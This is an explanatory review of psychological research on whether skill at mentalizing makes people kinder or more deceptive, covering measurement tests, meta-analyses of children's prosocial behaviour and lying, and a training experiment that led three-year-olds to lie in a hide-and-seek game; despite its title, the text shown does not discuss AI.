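# Does skill at reading minds make people kinder or more manipulative? The human evidence, and what it implies for AI

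## What mentalizing is and how psychologists measure it

Mentalizing is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, intends or feels. Most psychologists use the term interchangeably with "theory of mind". People use this ability to guess why a friend has gone quiet or to judge whether a stranger on the phone is telling the truth. At first, researchers studied it mainly in young children and autistic people. Over the past two decades, they have also studied how it varies among healthy adults.

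Psychologists disagree about whether skill at reading minds favours kindness or manipulation. It may lead people to care for others, because understanding what someone feels may make it hard to stay indifferent. Or it may mostly help people exploit others, since lies, flattery and threats work better when the speaker has correctly guessed the target's beliefs and fears. It may also simply serve whatever motive a person already has. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a review of empathy in manipulative and callous personalities, cites some researchers who treat the understanding of others as a restraint on harmful behaviour and others who have studied its use in cheating and manipulation.

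These answers lead to different but overlapping predictions. In a correlational study, researchers measure how well each person mentalizes and how that person treats others, then check whether the two go together. If skill produces care, better mindreaders should show more prosocial behaviour, meaning voluntary action that benefits someone else, such as helping, sharing or comforting. If it produces exploitation, they should lie and manipulate more. If it serves existing motives, the result depends on who is in the sample. The skill will make kind people better at helping and callous people better at exploiting, so the average correlation may be near zero. It may also be positive in a sample such as an ordinary nursery class, where most children probably mean well most of the time. A modest positive correlation between mentalizing and kindness therefore fits both the first view and the third.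 To separate them, researchers also have to measure motive and test whether it is a moderator, meaning a factor that changes the size or direction of the link between skill and behaviour.

Training studies give a sharper test. Researchers teach mentalizing to a randomly chosen group, teach the rest something unrelated, and compare how the two groups behave afterwards. If skill produces care, the trained group should become kinder, and if it produces exploitation, they should become more deceptive. If skill serves people's motives, whatever those are, the trained group should get better at helping when they want to help and at deceiving when they want to deceive. In that case, a course that changes what people want should also change how they treat others, even if they read minds no more accurately than before.

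### What the words mean

Mentalizing is working out what another person thinks or feels. For example, a car salesperson might notice that a customer keeps turning back to the page with the monthly payments and answers questions a little too fast. The salesperson sees that she is anxious and works out that she thinks she can't afford the loan and doesn't want to say so. This is also what most authors mean by cognitive empathy, which doesn't require feeling anything in response.

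If the salesperson's own stomach tightens as he watches her, he is experiencing affective empathy, which means feeling something in response to another person's feelings. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, adds to this usual definition that the person must know the feeling began in someone else. Otherwise the emotion has only spread from one person to the other, as it does among babies.

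Compassion, or empathic concern, is warmth towards someone in need and a wish for them to be better off. A compassionate salesperson wants the customer to go home with a car she can afford, and he can want this without feeling anxious himself. Singer distinguishes compassion from shared distress because they can lead to opposite behaviour. People who take on too much of another person's suffering often want to get away from that person.

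Reading the customer accurately doesn't determine what the salesperson does next. He could use what he has understood to show her a cheaper model, or he could tell her that the discount ends tonight, knowing that an anxious customer in a hurry may sign.

"Affective theory of mind" means working out what someone feels, as opposed to what they believe or intend. It is often confused with affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn readers not to mix the two up. For example, a salesperson who notices a customer's anxiety but feels nothing has good affective theory of mind and no affective empathy. Singer reports no significant correlation between how strongly people empathize and how well they mentalize, which suggests that the capacities are also separate in practice.

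The field's vocabulary is confusing enough that 45 specialists tried to standardize it. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) collected definitions from the panel and put agreed versions to a vote. Ninety percent accepted a definition of mentalizing as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The group advised researchers to replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", and "affective theory of mind" with "mentalizing about affective states". They reserved "perspective-taking" for mentalizing by adopting the other person's point of view. They also wanted to narrow "theory of mind" to the everyday knowledge about minds that people draw on when they mentalize, although two thirds of the panel had been using it as a synonym for mentalizing. Most of the research on kindness and manipulation predates these recommendations,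 so the discarded terms are still common in it.

A last distinction is between ability, which is how accurately a person can mentalize when asked to, and propensity, which is how much they do it unprompted. A salesperson may be excellent at reading customers but never try to read the ones who look poor.

### How the tests work

The oldest standard measure is the false-belief task. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* describes the version that the psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised for children from about the age of four. A boy puts an object in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is away. The experimenter asks where the boy will look when he comes back. A child who understands that people can be wrong points to the cupboard, and a child who does not understand this points to where the object really is. In a harder, second-order version, the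 boy secretly watches his mother move the object, and the experimenter asks where the mother thinks he will look. The right answer is still the cupboard, even though the boy knows the object has moved.

Adults find the false-belief task easy, so experimenters have had to adapt it. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees, 2026) used a story about a girl called Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Half the participants read that her sister then moves the violin to a red container. The other half read only that the sister comes into the room. In both versions the sister rearranges the containers, and participants give the percentage chance that Vicki will look first in each one. If participants who know about the move give the red container a higher percentage than those who don't, their own knowledge has influenced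 their judgment of what Vicki thinks. Birch and Bloom, who introduced this version of the task in 2007, found this effect in adults and called it a curse of knowledge. The method works for comparing groups but is less useful for ranking individuals, because no single percentage counts as correct.

Faux pas stories are more like daily life. *Empathy and Violence in Schizophrenia and Antisocial Personality Disorder* includes one in which a company director tells his staff that an accountant is in hospital with cancer. A technician who arrives late and misses the announcement starts a joke about a patient with terminal cancer. Participants are asked whether anyone said something inappropriate, who said it, why it was inappropriate, why he said it, whether the technician knew about the illness, and how the director felt. To get everything right, a participant has to see that the technician did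 not know and that the remark hurt anyway. Someone who doesn't realize that he did not know will think he was being cruel. The usual set, which *The cerebellum is linked to theory of mind alterations in autism* describes, has ten such stories and ten control stories with a minor conflict and no faux pas. Some test batteries, such as the one in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*, also check whether people remember the story and follow its plain facts, so that researchers don't mistake poor memory for poor mentalizing.

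The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, uses photographs instead of a story. Participants see 36 photographs of the eye region of actors' faces and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Each correct choice earns a point.

The Movie Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) comes closest to watching real people. Participants watch film scenes of characters interacting and answer four-option multiple-choice questions about what the characters think, feel or intend. Some wrong answers reflect too little mentalizing, such as missing an obvious motive, and others reflect too much, such as reading a plot into an innocent remark.

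Psychologists also use questionnaires in which people rate themselves. The Basic Empathy Scale has nine items on cognitive empathy and eleven on affective empathy, and the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy has nineteen and twelve. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, also common, has separate scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy. Questionnaires are cheap and quick, which probably explains much of their popularity. All the empathy instruments that Shukla and Upadhyay describe for the studies in their review are self-report questionnaires.

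### What the tests capture

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, went through the classic tests and concluded that most of them do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They set two criteria for a true mentalizing task:

1. Participants must have to represent a mental state in order to succeed.
2. Participants must have to keep their own mental state apart from the other person's.

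A false-belief task meets both criteria. The participant knows where the object is but has to set that knowledge aside and answer from the boy's point of view. The Eyes Test meets neither, at least as Song and colleagues apply the criteria. A participant can match a look to the word "worried" without thinking about what the person is worried about. The participant also has no conflicting view of their own to set aside. Some researchers therefore regard the Eyes Test as a test of emotion recognition.

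Song and colleagues coded every task in their review of psychopathic traits against these criteria. False-belief tasks, faux pas stories and the MASC passed. The Eyes Test failed, as did a test with animated shapes whose movements suggest intentions. A cartoon task passed the first criterion but failed the second. Of the 142 results they pooled, 87 came from tasks that failed at least one criterion.

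A further problem is that most tests used with adults were not built to detect differences between individuals. In *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024) found 75 measures in 273 studies, and only about a third had been built for that purpose. They treat an average above 80% of the maximum score as a ceiling effect, meaning that so many people do well that the test cannot separate the good from the very good. The table shows their figures next to the coding by Song and colleagues.

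| Test | Studies using it, of 273 | Average adult score | Meets both criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief task (first- and second-order) | 8 | 91% | Yes |
| Faux pas stories | 28 | 86% | Yes |
| Eyes Test | 149 | 72% | No |
| MASC | 11 | 74% | Yes |

The false-belief and faux pas tasks measure mentalizing but are too easy for most adults. More than half of the studies used the Eyes Test, which separates adults well but may measure something else. On these figures the MASC looks like the best of the four, but it appears in only 11 studies, and Yeung and colleagues found none that checked whether its scores correlate with the real-life behaviour or social outcomes that mentalizing should affect. Across the eight most popular tests, they found only nine studies with any such evidence, four of them favourable. It is therefore unclear whether the adult tests measure anything that matters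 in social life, which is a serious gap for anyone asking whether mindreaders are kind or manipulative.

The answer keys are also questionable. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, a post by the autism research group CRAE, points out that the "correct" answer in many traditional tasks is whatever most people would say. Most people would call a crying actor sad, though the actor probably isn't. The characters are also strangers to the participant. In ordinary life people read partners, colleagues and rivals they know well, which may take a different skill from reading strangers.

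Questionnaires are worse than any of these measures. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants in a meta-analysis. People's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation between people's scores on cognitive empathy tasks. Ratings of affective empathy, which are supposed to measure something else, predicted task performance about as well. The result was similar for children and adults, and for clinical or forensic groups and everyone else.

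People may lack the insight to judge their own mindreading. Shukla and Upadhyay cite another explanation for such mismatches, that self-reported empathy reflects the wish to empathize more than the skill. If so, questionnaires measure something closer to propensity than to ability. Either way, when a study finds that manipulative people have normal cognitive empathy, the first thing to check is whether it used a test or a questionnaire.

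### Reading a small correlation

Most results in this field are correlations, written *r*, which show how closely two measures vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means no linear relation, 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both measures rise together, and −1 means a perfect linear relation in which one falls as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, so Murphy and Lilienfeld's 1% corresponds to a correlation of about .10.

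Shared variance means little to most readers. A more intuitive figure is the chance that someone above the median on one measure (in the top half) is also above the median on the other. If both measures follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, this chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The formula has a simple geometry behind it. Plot people as a round cloud of points and draw the two measures as two directions through its centre, at an angle θ whose cosine is *r*. Each measure puts half the cloud above its median. The people above the median on both lie in a wedge of angle π − θ, which holds a share (π − θ)/2π of the whole cloud. Dividing by the half who are above the median on the first measure gives 1 − θ/π, and because θ = π/2 − arcsin(*r*), this equals the expression above.

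Someone in the top half on one measure has a 50% chance of being in the top half on another if the two are uncorrelated, and a two-thirds chance if they correlate at *r* = .5. Yeung and colleagues use .19 as their threshold for a meaningful link, since that is the median correlation in research on individual differences. If mentalizing and kindness correlated at .19, then of 100 people in the top half for mentalizing, 56 would be in the top half for kindness. The chance is about 53% for self-rated and tested cognitive empathy. It is 46% for psychopathic traits and mentalizing scores, based on the correlation of −.126 that Song and colleagues report. Links of this size can matter across a large population, but they are of almost no use for predicting how a given person will score.

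A correlation can also be small because random error in a test, or many people scoring near the maximum, hides part of the relation. Yeung and colleagues looked at 27 correlations among the eight most popular mentalizing tests, which should agree with one another, and 18 reached .19. Correcting for random error raised the number to 21. Unreliable tests therefore explain some of the weak correlations, but several of these tests may not measure the same ability.

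A correlation of any size can also mislead for other reasons. One is confounding, in which another factor drives both measures. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, raises the possibility that mentalizing tasks partly measure general cognitive ability. A bright child might do well on false-belief stories and also get on better with classmates for reasons unrelated to mentalizing. Causation can also run in the other direction, since kind children may attract more friends and so get more practice at reading minds.

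Readers of a meta-analysis should also check for heterogeneity, which means that the true effect differs from study to study. Researchers often report it as I², the share of variation between results that sampling error does not explain. When I² is 80%, the average may describe few of the studies, and it makes sense to look for moderators.

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are published and studies that found nothing are not, which inflates the average effect. Researchers check for it by testing whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones (Egger's test), or by estimating which results are missing and adding them (trim-and-fill). Both methods infer missing studies from asymmetry in the published results, but that asymmetry can have other causes, such as small studies recruiting more extreme groups.

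## Do children who understand minds better behave more kindly?

On average they do, but only slightly. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found that children with higher mentalizing scores also tended to score higher on prosocial behaviour. The correlation was *r* = .19, which Imuta and colleagues call relatively weak.

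Researchers measure children's kindness in several ways, all of them imperfect. They ask parents or teachers to rate a child, ask classmates to name the helpful ones, ask older children to rate themselves, watch children play, or stage a situation in which someone needs help. Teachers see each child among many others, but they may rate a pupil as kind just because the pupil is bright or likeable. Parents' ratings tend to be less consistent. Older children know which answers make them look good, so their ratings of themselves may be inflated.

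Imuta and colleagues found this link for helping, cooperating and comforting. It was about as strong for tests of understanding thoughts as for tests of understanding feelings, and it did not depend on whether the test required reasoning about false beliefs. This is mildly reassuring, because many popular tests may measure emotion recognition more than mentalizing, and the link doesn't come only from those tests. But we would expect the same pattern if all the tests partly measured something more general, such as language.

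The association was similar for boys and girls, and slightly stronger in children aged six and over. Some later papers describe the result differently. In *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, for example, Brazzelli and colleagues say that Imuta and colleagues found a stronger link in girls, which contradicts the abstract of the original paper. They also note that only seven of the 76 studies included children under three, so the average is weak evidence about toddlers.

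### Mentalizing compared with empathy

*Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports two meta-analyses of young people aged 2 to 19. The first covered 24 studies with 16,265 participants and found a correlation of .24 between mentalizing and prosocial behaviour (95% confidence interval .18 to .31). This is higher than the earlier meta-analysis's correlation, but about two thirds of the results came from questionnaires in which young people rated their own perspective-taking, and such ratings are very weak evidence of ability. For laboratory tasks alone the correlation was .20, almost the same as in the earlier meta-analysis.

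Qiu and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but the results they pooled varied widely. Sampling error explained only about 17% of the variation, and age group, culture and who rated the child's kindness did not significantly explain the rest. The true link therefore probably differs a good deal from one setting to another, for reasons that are still unknown.

Qiu and colleagues' second meta-analysis, of 29 studies with 23,304 participants, found a correlation of .36 between empathy and prosocial behaviour. At that correlation, about 62 of every 100 children in the top half for empathy would also be in the top half for kindness. They conclude that empathy affects prosocial behaviour more than mentalizing does. They regard mentalizing as a neutral tool that leads a child to help others only if the child also has empathy.

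The difference between .24 and .36 is less solid than it looks, because the correlations depend on who judged the child's kindness:

| Who judged the child's kindness | Correlation with mentalizing | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| The child | .28 | .40 |
| Parents | .12 (not significant) | .27 |
| Teachers | .17 | .07 (not significant) |
| Peers, observers or several sources | .30 | .39 |
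| All results | .24 | .36 |

Most of the empathy results are in the first row. A teenager who wants to seem caring will probably claim both to feel for other people and to help them, and this alone can produce a correlation. When teachers judged kindness, empathy barely predicted it. Qiu and colleagues suspect the teachers' ratings are at fault, because teachers may miss a good deal of kind behaviour or favour certain pupils. The teacher figures also rest on only eight results for empathy and ten for mentalizing, so they weaken the case that empathy matters more but don't show that mentalizing does.

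Mentalizing may still need empathy to make children more helpful, but researchers can't test this with two separate averages. They would have to measure both traits in the same children and check whether good mindreaders are more helpful only when they are also empathic.

### Which comes first

Imuta and colleagues used measures of mentalizing and kindness taken at about the same time, so their result can't show which leads to which. Qiu and colleagues included follow-up studies, in which researchers measured mentalizing first and kindness later, but pooled these with the rest without comparing the two kinds, so their average doesn't show that earlier mentalizing predicts later kindness.

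Some individual studies suggest that they do. In *Longitudinal effects of theory of mind on later peer relations* (2012), Caputi and colleagues followed 70 children across the start of primary school. They measured mentalizing, prosocial behaviour and verbal ability at ages five, six and seven, and at the last two ages they also asked classmates whom they liked and disliked. Children who mentalized better early on improved more in prosocial behaviour, and that improvement predicted greater acceptance and less rejection by their classmates. Because the finding concerns improvement, it doesn't just reflect kind five-year-olds staying kind.

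*Young Children's Theory of Mind Predicts More Sharing With Friends Over Time* (2018) reports a narrower effect. Children aged three to six chose whether to share rewards with close friends, children who were not their friends, or strangers, and 102 of the original 145 repeated the task about ten months later. Mentalizing predicted more sharing with friends over time. Sharing with friends is kind, but friends can return the favour, so the result could reflect calculation about as easily as care.

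In a study of 20 children aged three and four, Jenkins and Wilde Astington (2000), in *Theory of Mind and Social Behavior*, found that false-belief scores predicted how much a child later planned pretend play jointly with a friend, even after controlling for age, language and the child's earlier planning. Joint planning isn't quite the same as kindness, since a bossy child might also do a lot of it. They found no evidence that social behaviour predicted later mentalizing, but 20 children are far too few to rule this out.

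Small samples are a problem for all three studies. If the true correlation is .19, a typical study of 70 children would give a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .41. Many studies of that size would fail to detect the correlation, and those that reached significance would tend to overestimate it.

Kindness may also improve mindreading by giving children more practice at it. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* offers this as one explanation for the correlation, and research on popularity is consistent with it. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015), Virginia Slaughter and colleagues pooled 20 studies of 2,096 children up to the age of ten and found that better mindreaders were more popular, again with *r* = .19. The correlation was .30 for girls and .12 for boys. The studies measured popularity through classmates' nominations and teachers' ratings,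 according to a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2015).

Mentalizing well could make children popular, being popular could give them practice at mentalizing, or both could be true. Popular children are also not necessarily kind, because classmates may like them for being funny or good at flattery.

More direct evidence for the reverse path concerns moral judgment. *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012) tested 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year. Children who thought moral transgressions were wrong whatever an authority said had more mature mentalizing six months later. Children who judge hitting to be wrong may still hit, so this supports the reverse path for kindness only indirectly.

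### Age, language and self-control

Age is the most obvious factor that might drive both mentalizing and kindness. Between two and twelve, children get better at reading minds and, in most studies, also behave more prosocially. If a study mixes four-year-olds with seven-year-olds, the older children will tend to score higher on both measures even if neither affects the other. In the mentalizing analysis by Qiu and colleagues, 84 of the 88 results were simple correlations, which don't adjust for age or anything else.

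Language ability may also explain the link between false-belief understanding and kindness. A child with a large vocabulary follows the false-belief story more easily, and may also be better at comforting a friend or settling a quarrel over a toy. *False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability*, a study of preschoolers, treats language and false-belief understanding as two ways that understanding emotions leads to prosocial behaviour. If so, an effect of language may look like an effect of false-belief understanding in a study that measures only the latter.

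Another possible factor is executive function, the set of skills for holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. In a false-belief task, children have to resist pointing to where the object really is, just as they have to resist eating all the sweets if they are to share them. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between the two. In older children, the longitudinal study *Relations Between Theory of Mind and Executive Function in Middle Childhood* reports that early working memory predicted later mentalizing, but not the reverse.

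The link between executive function and kindness is less clear. *Bidirectional associations between executive function* (Glatley, Ribner and Ahmed, 2026) found that children with better executive function were also more prosocial, but it found no two-way influence between executive function and social behaviour within the same child over time. This suggests that the link reflects stable differences between children, perhaps in temperament or home life, more than one skill affecting the other. *Prosocial behavior is related to later executive function during early childhood* (Moriguchi, Shinohara and colleagues, 2020) studied 64 preschoolers and found that early kindness was associated with later executive function, which is the reverse of the order a common-cause explanation requires.

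A little arithmetic shows how much a common cause would have to explain. If a factor *C* drives both mentalizing (*M*) and kindness (*K*), and the two have no other connection, then in a linear model

*r*(*M*, *K*) = *r*(*C*, *M*) × *r*(*C*, *K*).

If executive function correlates with mentalizing at .4, it would have to correlate with kindness at about .48 (.19/.4) to produce the whole observed link of .19. That is higher than any correlation with kindness in the table above, so executive function alone probably doesn't explain the whole link. Age, language and executive function together might. The link is small enough that a few modest common causes could produce most of it.

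### What training can show

Randomized training studies avoid these problems, and the training does improve mentalizing. Hofmann, Doan and colleagues (2016), in *Training Children's Theory-of-Mind*, pooled 45 controlled studies of 1,529 children with an average age of just over five. The trained children ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation ahead of the controls (*g* = 0.75). If scores are normally distributed, the average trained child would do better than about 77% of untrained children. Longer sessions produced larger gains. The effect was also larger in studies where the control group did some other activity, so it is unlikely to come only from extra adult attention.

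Fewer trials have looked at how children treat others afterwards. Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018), in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, used data from a randomized trial with 135 autistic children aged 8 to 13. They used structured observation to assess how each child responded to another person's feelings before and after the course. The trained children improved more than those still on a waiting list. This is the most direct evidence here that teaching mentalizing can change behaviour towards others. However, the waitlisted children had no alternative activity, so time with a trainer or practice in a group might explain some of the gain. Autistic children who find mentalizing hard may also benefit in ways that other children would not, since a child who already notices that a friend is upset has less to learn.

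Trials with schoolchildren often report gains in mentalizing itself. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which teachers led four sessions of stories and discussion about mental states for 72 children aged eight and nine. The trained children did better on mentalizing tasks straight afterwards and two months later. In another trial, 91 children aged nine and ten talked about either mental states or physical events, and those who discussed mental states made more progress in mentalizing. Neither result shows whether the children became kinder. In other experiments, mentalizing training led three-year-olds to lie.

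Even a well-designed trial might miss an effect on kindness. Suppose the whole correlation of .19 is causal, and training raises real mentalizing ability by 0.75 standard deviations. Kindness should then rise by about .19 × 0.75, or 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 770 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. The total, over 1,500, is about as many children as took part in the 45 studies that Hofmann and colleagues pooled. A null result from a trial with 80 children would be very weak evidence that training doesn't affect kindness. A large effect from such a trial would suggest that the training had taught something besides mentalizing, such as rules about how to behave.

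### Where the link weakens or reverses

Some studies find the link in only one sex, but they don't agree on which. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* reports it only for girls, and cites earlier work by Yagmurlu that found it only for boys. In the newer study, the boys understood minds as well as the girls did, but school staff rated them as less prosocial. Boys may use the skill differently, or staff may overlook some of what boys do for each other. Chance is a simpler explanation, because when researchers split a modest sample by sex, a weak correlation will often reach significance in only one group. Across 76 studies, Imuta and colleagues found similar links for boys and girls.

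The most striking exception concerns age. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) tested 204 people in Beijing, including 48 children aged 8 to 10 and 45 adolescents aged 13 to 15. Participants heard five stories and explained why a character said what they said. In one, a captured soldier tells the enemy where his army's tanks really are, because he expects them to think he is lying. The other stories involved a lie, a white lie, irony and persuasion.

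The experimenter then said that another participant was unavailable and asked for help with that person's survey. People could refuse, or agree to answer any number of the ten questions. This measure is better than a questionnaire in one respect, because those who agreed had to give up some time.

The adolescents' total mentalizing scores correlated at −.38 with the number of questions they took on, so better mindreaders helped less. The children's total scores correlated at .17 with whether they helped and at .20 with how much, but neither correlation was significant. Only two individual stories gave significant positive results among the children. The adults showed no significant link. Of the two relations the paper describes, positive in childhood and negative in adolescence, only the negative one is well supported, although the children's correlations are close to what Imuta and colleagues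 would lead us to expect.

Hao and Liu ran many tests without correcting for their number. For helping alone, they report 48 correlations across the four age groups. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .001, and the only result that passes is that adolescents who understood the white lie better helped less (*r* = −.55). But Hao and Liu had predicted a negative link in adolescence. The two age groups also seem to differ, since a standard comparison of .20 with −.38 in samples of this size gives a *p*-value of about .005 before correction.

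Other research on adolescents points the other way. Qiu and colleagues found an average correlation of .26 at ages 12 to 19, within .01 of the correlation for younger schoolchildren. However, much of the evidence in their analysis is self-reported, whereas Hao and Liu measured what people did. The reversal may be real, but someone needs to replicate it with a larger sample.

Hao and Liu suggest that the reversal happens because what earns popularity changes with age. Younger children gain friends by being kind, while some kinds of antisocial behaviour go with popularity among teenagers, and good mindreaders adapt to what their peers reward. This is plausible in general but doesn't fit the task very well, because turning down an experimenter's survey doesn't make a teenager popular. Perhaps the more perceptive teenagers understood that the experimenter meant it when she said helping was voluntary,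 and had no strong wish to help.

*A Systematic Review of Theory of Mind's Precursors and Functions*, which covers 87 longitudinal studies of children and adolescents, found that better mentalizing generally led to better peer relationships and a greater desire to behave prosocially. But victimized young people with highly developed mentalizing sometimes became more aggressive. Motive may also explain this exception. They had a reason to retaliate, and knowing what would hurt or frighten another child may have made it easier.

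## Teaching three-year-olds about beliefs, and the lying that followed

The most direct evidence on mentalizing and deception comes from an experiment in China. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) taught three-year-olds about other people's beliefs and then gave them a chance to win prizes by deceiving an adult.

The researchers used a hide-and-seek game. The child hides a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes are closed. The experimenter then opens her eyes, asks where the sweet is, and picks whichever cup the child points to. The child wins the sweet only by pointing to the empty cup. According to *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the study, each child had picked a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning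 ten sweets.

The researchers kept only children who told the truth in all ten rounds, which left 42. They randomly assigned these children to lessons on mental states or on physical concepts such as quantity. Both groups had six sessions, one every other day. In one of the lessons on mental states, the child saw a pencil box, said what was probably inside, and then found that it didn't contain pencils. The trainer asked what someone who hadn't looked would expect to find.

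Children who had these lessons improved on mentalizing tasks, and the others did not. The trained children also started to lie. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports that they lied in about six rounds in ten, compared with fewer than two in ten for the controls. The difference lasted for more than a month. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that both groups lied more and more when they played on six consecutive days after the training, though the trained children lied more throughout. Some children can apparently learn to lie without the lessons, just by losing often enough.

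The average of six lies in ten rounds in the 2015 experiment probably comes from a mix of children who lied in nearly every round and children who rarely or never lied. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), which used the same game, found an average of 4.55 lies in ten rounds and a standard deviation of 4.56. The standard deviation would be about 1.6 if every child had lied at random at that rate, and about 5 if every child had lied either always or never. Most children in that study had therefore either found the winning move and kept using it or not found it at all.

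### Why the experiment shows cause

Age or language ability could produce a correlation between mentalizing and lying, just as with kindness. Random assignment addresses this, because the two groups should on average match in both, and in anything the researchers didn't measure. No child lied at the start of the study, so the later difference can't be left over from before the training. The control lessons rule out the possibility that children lied more because six sessions with a friendly adult had put them at ease.

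The trial was randomized, but it was small, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and the scores had a standard deviation of about 4, roughly what later studies of this game report. The 95% confidence interval for a gap of four rounds would then run from about 1.5 to 6.5. The effect is very probably real, but it could be modest or very large.

Lombrozo concludes that children need a basic theory of mind to lie in words, which goes a little further than the experiment does. The experiment shows that lessons about minds are enough to get many three-year-olds to lie, but not that children never lie without that understanding. The control children occasionally lied too, even though their mentalizing scores hadn't improved.

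### What the game leaves out

Although the paper's title calls the children honest, they probably weren't telling the truth out of honesty. Lombrozo describes them watching in dismay as the experimenter took the sweet, round after round, and attributes their failure to lie at least partly to not understanding that someone else's belief can differ from the truth. If so, the lessons showed the children how to get something they already wanted, rather than weakening a moral scruple.

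The lie is also nearly harmless. An adult set up the game, explained that the child wins if the adult guesses wrong, and lost only a sweet. Pointing to the wrong cup is closer to bluffing at cards than to betraying a friend. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, seem to see the game this way too, since they suggest mentalizing scores might help select children for competitive games such as chess.

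Nobody in the game was upset or needed help, so we can't tell whether the same lessons would also have made the children quicker to comfort someone. We also can't tell whether learning to read minds makes children exploitative or just helps them get what they already want, because either would lead children who wanted the sweets to lie more. The experiment does count against the idea that understanding minds is enough to stop children from deceiving people.

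### Selfish and kind lies across many studies

Testing whether mentalizing favours selfish lies in particular requires comparing them with kind ones. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) did this in a meta-analysis of 81 studies with 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. Overall, children who were better at mentalizing lied more or understood lies better. The correlation was .23, about as strong as the link between mentalizing and kindness (*r* = .19). Of 100 children in the top half for mentalizing, about 57 would be in the top half for lying.

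Lee and Imuta tested four possible moderators, and two made a significant difference. The strength of the link depended on what the task required the child to do with the lie, and it was stronger for first-order mentalizing tests than for the harder, second-order kind. It did not differ significantly between collectivist and individualist cultures, which is somewhat reassuring because all the studies of individual samples described so far in this section took place in China.

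The link between mentalizing and lying also didn't differ significantly between selfish lies, such as denying a misdeed or misleading someone to win a prize, and kind lies, such as telling someone that you love a present you don't want. We would expect a stronger link for selfish lies if mentalizing mainly equipped children to exploit others, and a stronger link for kind lies, perhaps with a negative one for selfish lies, if it mainly made them care. Lee and Imuta found neither pattern. The correlation of .23 is therefore poor evidence that good mindreaders are manipulative, because it reflects politeness and generosity as well as greed. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two links are equal, but Gao and colleagues describe them as comparable in size.

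A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021), also found a small link, but a weaker one. The correlation was .17 across 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. The estimates may differ because Lee and Imuta included tests of whether children understand lies, which resemble mentalizing tests more closely than lying does.

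Sai and colleagues also found a correlation of .13 between lying and executive function, which helps children hold back the true answer. But executive function doesn't explain much of the link between mentalizing and lying. If executive function correlates with mentalizing at about .4, it alone would produce a correlation of only about .05 (.4 × .13) between mentalizing and lying.

### What children need to understand before they lie

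The 2015 lessons focused on false beliefs. Zhao and colleagues' results complicate the natural assumption that a child has to understand false beliefs to create one. They tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of 46 months. Each time, the children played ten rounds of hide-and-seek and answered questions on five aspects of mentalizing. Their average number of lies rose from 4.55 to 6.21 and then to 8.43.

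Children who understood at the first test that other people can want different things lied more at the second, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had lied before. Understanding that another person may not know what you know predicted more lying between the second and third tests, but this result just missed significance (*p* = .056). Understanding that other people can hold false beliefs did not predict later lying.

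To win this game, a child may only need to realize that the experimenter wants the sticker too and doesn't know where it is. But the evidence for this is weak. At the first test, 91% of the children already understood that people can want different things, so the result depends on about nine children who didn't. Only about 10% passed the false-belief question at that point, and 30% at the second test. With one question per ability and so few children passing, a real effect of false-belief understanding could easily go unnoticed.

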